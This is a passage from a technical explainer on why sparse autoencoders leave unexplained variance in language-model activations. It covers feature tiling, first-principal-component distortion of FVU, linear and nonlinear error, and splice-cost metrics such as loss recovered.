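For instance, if a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens and $\beta = 0.05$, its thousandth latent lowers the expected loss by about $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 1000^{-1.05} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Learning a separate feature that occurs on one token in a million lowers the loss by at most $10^{-6}$. The SAE would put about 3,300 latents on the common feature before it learned the rare one.

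When every feature has such a curve, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$ if $\alpha < \beta$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of discovered features per latent tends to zero. A single curved feature can be enough to keep this ratio low. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, with $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, 100 million latents yielded 3 million discovered features.

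Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, and their evidence is mixed. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. One speculative estimate of $\alpha$, based on the scaling exponents of language models, is 0.07 to 0.34, which would be unfavorable. They also estimated $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. With latents ranked from most to least frequent, the frequency fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative.

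The best reason for optimism is that real features probably vary in strength as well as in position. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, the SAEs stopped tiling. They settled on about two latents per dimension, one for each sign, and further latents brought no gain. Heavy tiling of a low-dimensional feature would also require many latents to point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, and relatively few did in a Gemma 2 2B layer. The pathological case is therefore possible but has little direct support in language models. A falling FVU can't rule it out, because tiling a common feature and discovering a rare one both lower the error.

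### How one direction can dominate the score

The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most, so it has the largest weight in the FVU. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at the middle layers of the ten language models they studied. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Early layers produce them, and they make later attention heads attend to those tokens.

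Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The total FVU splits exactly into an error along PC1 and an error in everything else, which Delisle and Tan call content:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

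This accounts for the gap between the two scores for Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, so everything else holds 0.112%. Leaving 33.0% of that remainder unexplained adds only $0.330 \times 0.00112 = 0.00037$ to the total FVU, which is why the explained variance could still be 99.96%. The reported error understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
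|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Qwen's SAE is the best in this table by reported FVU and Gemma 2 9B's is the worst, but Qwen's is the worst outside PC1.

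Fixing PC1 at its average value raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so PC1 certainly matters to the network's predictions, and one could argue that an SAE deserves credit for rebuilding it. But PC1 is a single number per token, and in some models it depends on little more than the token's position in the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced it in GPT-2 with its average for the same token position, the loss rose only from 3.929 to 3.933. A score made up almost entirely of PC1 is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the network represents a text as French or deceptive.

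The FVU outside PC1 is a better score, but it still weights each feature by the variance it contributes. If a feature appears on one token in a million and adds a squared length equal to the average variance when it does, missing it completely raises an SAE's FVU by one part in a million.

### Why the most important latents change with the seed

PC1 also complicates ranking latents by importance. Delisle and Tan define a latent's importance as the rise in the network's prediction loss when they set that latent to zero in the reconstruction. They trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, and counted a latent as matched if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE.

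In GPT-2, the most important latents were less repeatable than latents chosen at random. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia. Across all five models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match.

The reason is the ambiguity described earlier: $6 \times (1,0) = 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 5 \times (0.6, -0.8)$, and TopK does not favor either side. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there are infinitely many possible sideways directions, and each seed produces a different set of partly aligned latents. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, though here they tile a straight direction instead of a curve. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run.

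Tiles score highly on importance because removing one breaks the cancellation. In the sum above, removing the first tile leaves $(3, -4)$ instead of $(6, 0)$. The squared error is 25, of which 16 is sideways error that the SAE did not have before. If two tiles rebuild an activation of size $a$ along PC1 and each makes an angle $\theta$ with it, removing one gives a squared error of

$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}.$$

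With $a = 6$ and $\cos\theta = 0.1$ this is 900, whereas removing both tiles gives only 36.

Delisle and Tan checked this explanation by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. This alone reproduced 88–100% of the average rise in loss in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models. The top-ranked latents were therefore mostly ones whose partners depended on them.

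They also trained GPT-2 SAEs with a small penalty on the size of the latents, which favours latents aligned with PC1. The share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while $L_0$ and the FVU outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. Standard reconstruction scores therefore did not show whether the top-ranked latents would reappear with a different seed. The higher match rate may only reflect the penalty's bias.

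### What training without PC1 repairs

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting PC1 from every activation, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding PC1 back to the reconstruction before passing it to the network. They call this bypass. In the models where important latents had been less repeatable than ordinary ones, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% with bypass.

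Reconstruction also improved, much more in Qwen-2.5-7B than in the other models. In Qwen, the FVU outside PC1 fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the splice cost fell by 44%. In the other models, the FVU outside PC1 fell by 0.8–4.9% of its value. Qwen's improvement was larger partly because, on tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions related to PC1. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, but 99.4% of Qwen's improvement remained when Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate.

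Someone with an already trained SAE can drop from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 1–4% of the live latents and gives a similarly repeatable top 50 that contains more useful latents. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five top-ranked latents from a sentence with a different subject. With the original rankings, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With PC1-aligned latents excluded, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 dominates less, the success rate was about 65% either way.

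After bypass, the SAEs still left 11–28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Over the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of latents had a match in another run, about the same as before, so most seed instability has some other cause. The average accuracy of classifiers that used 20 latents to identify sentiment or topic changed by less than one percentage point. Automatic descriptions of the top latents predicted their firing better than before in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

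### Which models and tokens are affected

The problem depends on the model, the layer and the tokens researchers include. In both Gemma 2 models, the top latents were already repeatable before bypass, with 87% and 92% matched. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component held about 93% of the variance at a middle layer but only 11% at the last layer, where 96% of the top 50 latents had a match without any correction.

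Many massive activations sit on the first token of a text, so leaving that token out is an obvious fix. Whether it works varies a great deal:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when ranking latents raised the matched share of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70% with no retraining. Ignoring it in Qwen would help little, since a share of 99.68% still implies a factor of about 310. Even the Llama result depends on the special marker its tokenizer puts at the start of a text. Without that marker, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first token.

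Rescaling activations also reduces the distortion from PC1. For the same OpenAI SAE on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations, and 1.03 times on activations rescaled to length one. The GPT-4 scaling law uses rescaled activations, so PC1 probably distorts it much less than it distorts the figures for Qwen.

The developers of Qwen Scope, a 2026 release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, removed tokens with extreme activations before training. Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B on all tokens and got an FVU of 22.5%. Excluding the most extreme 0.8% of tokens raised the FVU to 32.9%, even though the SAE performed worst on those tokens. With them included, its squared error outside PC1 was about 21 times the variance there, but the variance along PC1 was so large that the overall FVU was still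 fairly low.

Excluding PC1 also reverses how two current releases compare. With 65,536 latents at a middle layer, the Gemma Scope 2 SAE for Gemma 3 1B has a lower FVU (11.3%) than the older Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B (17.7%), even though it uses fewer active latents. Outside PC1, the newer SAE's FVU is higher, at 24.8% compared with 22.0%.

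## What the unexplained part contains

A trained SAE is deterministic, so the activation completely determines the residual $e$, but this doesn't explain why there is a residual. The residual could contain noise from the activation itself, features missing from the dictionary, or errors the SAE makes in reconstructing features it does have. To investigate, Engels and colleagues tested how much of the residual a linear function of the activation can predict.

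### Predicting the residual from the activation

They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 300 passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and used the SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs rebuild early tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit two regressions and the other 97,000 to score them. Leaving out constant terms, the regressions are

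$$e \approx Bx, \qquad \lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a^\top x.$$

The matrix $B$ predicts every coordinate of the residual, while the vector $a$ predicts only its squared length. The score is $R^2$, the share of variance the prediction explains.

According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) are linearly predictable. Across individual SAEs, $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length.

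Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but $B$ does more than correct this shrinkage. If it only restored the missing length, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

The result for length could be explained if the residual is a sum of missing features. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 4 whenever they are present. The squared length of the residual is 9 with the first alone, 16 with the second alone and 25 with both. The probe $a = (3, 4)$ gives exactly these values, so the squared length is a linear function of the residual. But a probe could also succeed for other reasons. For example, if SAEs reconstruct source code poorly and the activation has a direction for source code, that direction will predict a large error whatever the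 error contains.

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well when the two SAEs differed more in size. Larger SAEs therefore have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, but the error is slightly smaller.

### Linear, nonlinear and introduced error

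Engels and colleagues call the predictable part $Bx$ the linear error and the rest, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. At middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, adding latents to the dictionary at a fixed $L_0$ reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. The nonlinear error fell when more latents were active, and at some other layers it was also slightly lower with larger dictionaries.

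For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve for total FVU as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The curve gives 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at a million. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, so each was roughly 16% of the variance. If the nonlinear part stays at 16%, the linear part shrinks to about 6% at a million latents, and $B$ predicts less than a third of the residual instead of half. If the extrapolation holds, some linear error would remain in a dictionary of any size, because the curve's floor of 18.6% is above 16%.

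To explain this pattern, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what a network represents is a sparse sum of directions. Suppose an SAE has learned the $m$ most common features. Its residual then has three parts:

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{j > m} a_j f_j}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{not sparse}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \le m} \left(a_j f_j - z_j d_j\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

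Dense$(x)$ is everything that no low-dimensional subspace contains, which could be Gaussian noise or some unknown kind of structure. Introduced error comes from the SAE itself. If "French" has strength 5 and its latent fires at 4, the shortfall of 1 is introduced error. There is more introduced error if the latent points in a slightly wrong direction or fires when no French is present.

They hypothesize that linear error consists mostly of missing features and Dense$(x)$, while nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. A linear map can pick out missing features if they lie in directions of their own, but it can't easily reproduce the mistakes of a nonlinear encoder. A wider dictionary has fewer missing features, so the linear error shrinks.

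They tested the method by treating an SAE's reconstructions as activations, since they knew every direction and strength in them. They removed latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the SAE's input to imitate Dense$(x)$, and added noise to its output to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the amounts of noise added, at 0.98 for Dense$(x)$ and 0.90 for introduced error. When they built the data from random directions, the method failed even without noise. The method therefore works if a network's features are arranged like an SAE's latents, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

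### Does the split correspond to anything?

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether linear and nonlinear error differ. They first repeated the squared-length regression on each part, across 329 SAEs. Linear error scored notably higher than nonlinear error, as expected if it contains more missing features. The activation itself scored almost perfectly, which they take as evidence that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. That inference is weak, because a vector with a large constant part would also score highly. If one coordinate is $10 + \delta$ and $\delta$ is small, its square is $100 + 20\delta + \delta^2$, which is nearly linear in $\delta$.

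They then took the residual from one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and trained one new SAE on its linear error and another on its nonlinear error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error. A language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict when the latents would fire. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from the SAE trained on linear error.

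These differences are small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of that error's variance, and its latents were almost as easy to describe. Introduced error could also produce readable latents. If the "French" latent's activation is often too small, the shortfall appears mainly on French text, and an SAE trained on the errors could learn a latent for it.

In the third test, Engels and colleagues spliced $\hat{x}$ plus one part of the residual into the network and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy came back. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more than its size would predict. This is the most informative of the three results because it means that nonlinear error can't simply be noise that the network ignores.

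### A better encoder

An SAE's encoder chooses latents in a single step, and this can leave out a latent that the reconstruction needs. Take three latents with directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad d_2 = (0.8,\, 0.6,\, 0), \quad d_3 = (0, 0, 1),$$

and let the encoder use the same directions as weights. For $x = (5, 0, 3)$ the encoder's sums are 5, 4 and 3, so TopK with $k = 2$ picks the first two. The reconstruction is $(8.2, 2.4, 0)$, which counts the first direction almost twice and misses the third. Yet $5d_1 + 3d_3$ would have been exact. A slower method could have found this by choosing $d_1$, subtracting its contribution, and looking at what remained.

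Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping the directions fixed and allowing the same number of latents on each token as before. This lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They suspect that it mainly fixed easy errors such as shrinkage.

A weak encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the residual in these dictionaries. The test doesn't fully rule it out, because gradient pursuit can also miss the best combination of directions. The directions were also trained alongside the simple encoder, and training with a better search might have produced different ones.

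Engels and colleagues had a little more success predicting the error from neighbouring parts of the network. SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's activation, the attention output and the MLP output each predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and 6–10% of the whole residual. The layer's own reconstruction $\hat{x}$ predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because $\hat{x}$ is part of the formula that defines nonlinear error.

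### Why predictable does not mean interpretable

If a linear map can predict an SAE's residual from the activation with a high $R^2$, the SAE consistently leaves out the same directions, whatever they contain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites this predictability as a sign of structured features that the SAE has not learned, but the regression doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first containing a feature and the second containing pure Gaussian noise, and an SAE reconstructs the first perfectly and ignores the second. The residual is $(0, x_2)$, which a linear map produces exactly by keeping the second coordinate, so $R^2$ is 100% even though the residual is only noise.

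The reverse mistake is possible too. Take three rare features in a plane, 120 degrees apart and equally common and strong, and an SAE that has learned only the first two. The residual is then almost entirely the third feature. But a linear map can't isolate the third feature, because the other two also have components along its direction. The best it can do is

$$Bx = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(f_3 \cdot x)\,f_3,$$

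which predicts only two thirds of the residual's variance. The other third counts as nonlinear error, although the SAE has introduced almost no error and the residual contains a perfectly ordinary missing feature. Superposition makes this situation likely in a real network, so some nonlinear error probably consists of missing features.

### Very rare features

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggested in a *Circuits Updates* note (2024) that most features may be too rare to find. An SAE with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude, the model being studied, also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features. Networks might also have features for memorised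 passages, which would be rarer still. He compared the SAE to a telescope that first shows only the brightest stars, and wrote that features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to resolve without much more efficient methods.

There is decent evidence that SAEs miss rare features. SAEs learn common concepts first, and when Korznikov and colleagues planted directions in synthetic data, the SAEs recovered only the most active ones. The advantage of single-domain SAEs is also consistent with this, since features that are rare in general data can be common in data from one domain.

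Rare features can produce a large residual, but only if ordinary tokens contain several of them at once. Suppose there are 100 million rare features, each present on one token in 10 million and nearly perpendicular to the rest. An average token then contains ten. If each adds a squared length equal to 1% of the total variance, together they contribute about 10%. Features for coffee shops alone can't produce a large residual on ordinary tokens, because most text does not mention coffee shops.

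Olah's argument is therefore a good reason to expect dictionaries to be incomplete, but it only weakly explains why a fifth of the variance is missing.

### Dense features

A sparse dictionary is poorly suited to a signal that is always present. But many SAEs contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers have wondered whether these are an artifact of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the activations.

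Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues identified what many dense latents do. Some track how far the token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. One fires on 16% of tokens and mostly affects output tokens that begin with R. Others lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the network predicts, though some of these affect its confidence in the prediction.

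The strangest group seems to change meaning with the text. One pair of latents at layer 12 tracked "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one passage, but "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the network towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For this pair, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage and 71% when they came from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions may keep track of the current topic. No fixed label would be right for these latents, even if the reconstruction were perfect.

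This evidence concerns dense signals that SAEs did reconstruct, so it is only indirect evidence about the residual. A latent that fires on half of all tokens takes up one of the limited places for active latents each time, so an SAE may leave out weaker dense signals in favor of sparse features. Engels and colleagues' Dense$(x)$ is also a stricter concept than a dense latent. An SAE can represent a few directions that are always active, but sixty latents can reconstruct only part of a signal that varies independently along a thousand directions.

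Delisle and Tan prove that two TopK SAEs can reconstruct the same direction exactly from sets of latents that are almost perpendicular to each other, so a small residual would not show that an SAE has identified a dense signal correctly.

### Features that are not single directions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures as points on curves or surfaces. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the network's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the network does.

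Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curved feature if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. The alternative is tiling, as in Michaud and colleagues' circles. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Rebuilding a curved feature took many more latents than the feature had dimensions. When the feature was the calendar year, most SAEs had latents for the final digit, which fired for one year in each decade, and other latents that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "dilution" for this mixture of capture and tiling.

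These SAEs mostly rebuilt the curved features, so the main problem was identification error, meaning that no single latent gave a useful view of them. Curvature alone may add little to the residual. If 12 latents sit evenly around a circle and one fires at a time, the average squared error is about 2.3% of the squared radius. With 48 latents it is 0.14%. If four latents point in the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes, and two can fire together, the error is zero. Surfaces with more dimensions are harder to cover with latents, so they could add more to the residual.

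Allowing more active latents can shrink the residual but make identification worse. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With more, several redundant latents fired for each point, and each latent became less specific.

A circle of weekdays still fits the idea that activations are sums of features, since the network can add a point on the circle to the rest of the activation. In another note in *Circuits Updates*, Olah argues that this additive property matters much more than whether each feature is one-dimensional. He thinks interpretability researchers would have to start over without it. Engels and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others that found "onion-like" features, which no linear subspace contains, in small recurrent networks.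 An SAE would struggle with these features, but it is not known how common they are in large language models.

### What a better dictionary would change

The explanations differ on what should reduce the residual. The last row shows what Engels and colleagues observed at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

| Source of the residual | More latents, same $L_0$ | More active latents | Better encoder, same directions |
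|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare features | Falls slowly | Little change | Little change |
| Dense signals | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Curved features | Falls as the tiles get finer | Falls until the latents span the surface | Little change |
| Weak encoder | Little change, or rises | Falls | Falls |
| *Observed* | *Linear part falls, nonlinear part doesn't* | *Nonlinear part falls* | *Total falls by 3–5%, nonlinear part barely changes* |

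No single explanation fits the whole last row. Rare or curved features could account for the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Dense signals fit the behaviour of the nonlinear part better, but so does error introduced by latents with slightly wrong directions. Gradient pursuit could not have corrected this error because it kept the directions fixed. Better training should reduce it but leave dense signals in place. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense side channel, a small set of directions that the SAE can use on every token without counting them towards $L_0$. If the nonlinear error fell sharply with such a channel, that would favour the dense explanation.

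Even a complete account of the residual's causes would not identify the concepts in it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with equal variance, "French" and "legal". One SAE drops the first and another drops the second. Both have an FVU of 50%, and a linear map predicts each residual perfectly, but only one of the reconstructions still contains "French". *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes, which can succeed on one reconstruction and fail on another with equal error and sparsity. It proposes an extra training term that penalises disagreement between probes fitted to $x$ and probes fitted to $\hat{x}$. For an existing SAE, someone with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe on $e$ to test whether the concept is in the residual.

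## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A probe can detect a concept in the residual, but it can't show whether the network was using that concept. Splicing, which runs the later layers on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$, tests this for the residual as a whole.

### Comparing the predictions

The increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction depends only on the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the actual next token. The loss on that token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, so a rise of 0.1 nats means that $p$ fell by about 10%.

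Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of predictions. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the spliced model gives it $Q(t)$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The two measures can differ. Suppose the right token is "tea". The original model gives 50% to "tea", 40% to "coffee" and 10% to "water", while the spliced model gives 50%, 10% and 40%. The splice leaves the cross-entropy loss on this token unchanged because "tea" kept its probability, but the KL divergence is $0.4 \ln 4 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.42$ nats.

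Delisle and Tan measured splice costs for their own SAEs, one model at a time:

| Model | Loss, original | Splice cost | Loss, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 3.196 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 2.814 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 2.625 |

These costs are sizeable compared with the differences between models in the same family. With the SAE spliced in, Pythia-6.9B predicts slightly worse than the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. Gemma 2 9B does better, with a splice cost equal to 36% of the difference between it and Gemma 2 2B.

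A small residual doesn't guarantee a small increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and this loss increase when they varied only the dictionary size. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than SAEs with other sparsity rules.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

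Many papers convert the splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered. They delete the layer's activations, usually by setting them to zero, and measure how much of the resulting damage the reconstruction avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{deleted}} - \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{deleted}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE spliced in and 13 with the activations deleted. Loss recovered is $10/11$, or 91%. Yet the spliced model is much worse than the original, because the typical probability it gives the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

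The score is high because the comparison is with a model that performs very badly once its activations are deleted. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8, so deleting the activations in this example is worse than guessing at random. An SAE that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still "recover" 20% of the loss.

*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a less extreme baseline, replacing the activations with their average over the dataset. If that gave a loss of 8 in the example, loss recovered would drop to 83% with the same SAE. This is a better baseline, but a reader still needs the raw losses to know how much the SAE raised the loss.

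Papers still rely on the percentage of loss recovered. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports 98.3% loss recovered and 77.6% explained variance for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, and takes the high recovery as confirmation that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behaviour. However, a result from GPT-4 shows that a reconstruction can score 98% and still seriously damage the model.

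### Converting lost performance into lost compute

Gao and colleagues proposed estimating how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. Language models improve predictably with compute, so the scaling curve for a family of models gives this estimate. In 2024, they spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the resulting loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against the zero baseline, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

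These two numbers are consistent because loss falls very slowly with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls as $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute. Training with ten times less compute then raises the loss by only 12%, for instance from 2 to 2.24. With a deleted loss of 13, loss recovered would still be 98%. Under the same assumption, a rise from 2 to 3 would correspond to about 3,300 times less compute.

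The compute measure reflects scale better, but it requires a scaling curve, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted may also fail on different things than a smaller model with the same loss. If the last few features a model learns each improve its predictions only slightly, an SAE could miss relatively few features and still cause a loss increase equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

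### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

A splice cost is hard to judge without knowing what some other error of the same size would do. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee made this comparison for GPT-2. For each activation he computed the distance to its reconstruction, then picked a random point $x_\epsilon$ at the same distance:

$$\lVert x_\epsilon - x \rVert = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert.$$

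He replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstructions, then with the random points, and compared the model's predictions over two million tokens. At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstructions did more damage, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random points.

Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so a few extreme tokens were not responsible. Shrinkage did not account for the gap either. SAE errors, unlike random ones, are correlated across a text and could have compounded across neighbouring tokens, but the ratio was still above two when he replaced the activation of a single token. For SAEs trained on attention layer outputs, the ratio was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

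He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. This was worrying because it suggested that SAEs were selectively losing information important to the network's computation.

The random baseline is the weak point of the comparison. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions and vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose later layers respond strongly to only 50 of those dimensions. A random error spreads evenly over all 768, so only 6.5% of its squared length falls in those 50. An error made of the network's own features could put far more there. A random error is therefore unusually harmless, and almost any realistic error would look harmful by comparison.

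Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer comparison. An earlier attempt, which Heimersheim had worked on, moved the activation towards another activation, either a real one or a random one with realistic statistics. But the direction from $x$ to another activation $y$ is $y - x$, so moving along it also erases part of $x$. An SAE error need not do this. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ that were both unrelated to the token in question. If activations are sums of features, this difference is too:

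$$x_1 - x_2 = \sum_j \left(a_j^{(1)} - a_j^{(2)}\right) f_j.$$

The new perturbation therefore consists of features, some with the wrong sign, and erases nothing in particular. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with his random points. With their own baseline, the damage was generally close to that from the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of $L_0$ values. It made little difference whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ were real activations or random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

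The objection is a good reason to measure SAE errors against a more realistic baseline. However, the match varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why. They also compared averages in one small model. Most importantly, their baseline does damage too, because it changes the activation by a random mixture of the network's own features. An SAE error that does equal damage is therefore about as bad as adding and removing features at random, as one would expect if the residual contains missing features. Gurnee's excess is no longer evidence of an extra pathology, but splicing in the reconstruction still degrades the model's output as much as before.

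*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this milder view with a different test. When researchers gradually move one activation towards another, GPT-2's output typically changes little at first and then abruptly. The abrupt change came only slightly later when the target was an activation's SAE reconstruction rather than the activation itself. GPT-2 thus responds to reconstructions much as it does to real activations, with a small systematic loss of information.

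### What happens on tasks

Loss on ordinary text averages over many abilities. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, also tested spliced models on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both have four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

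| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 58.3% |
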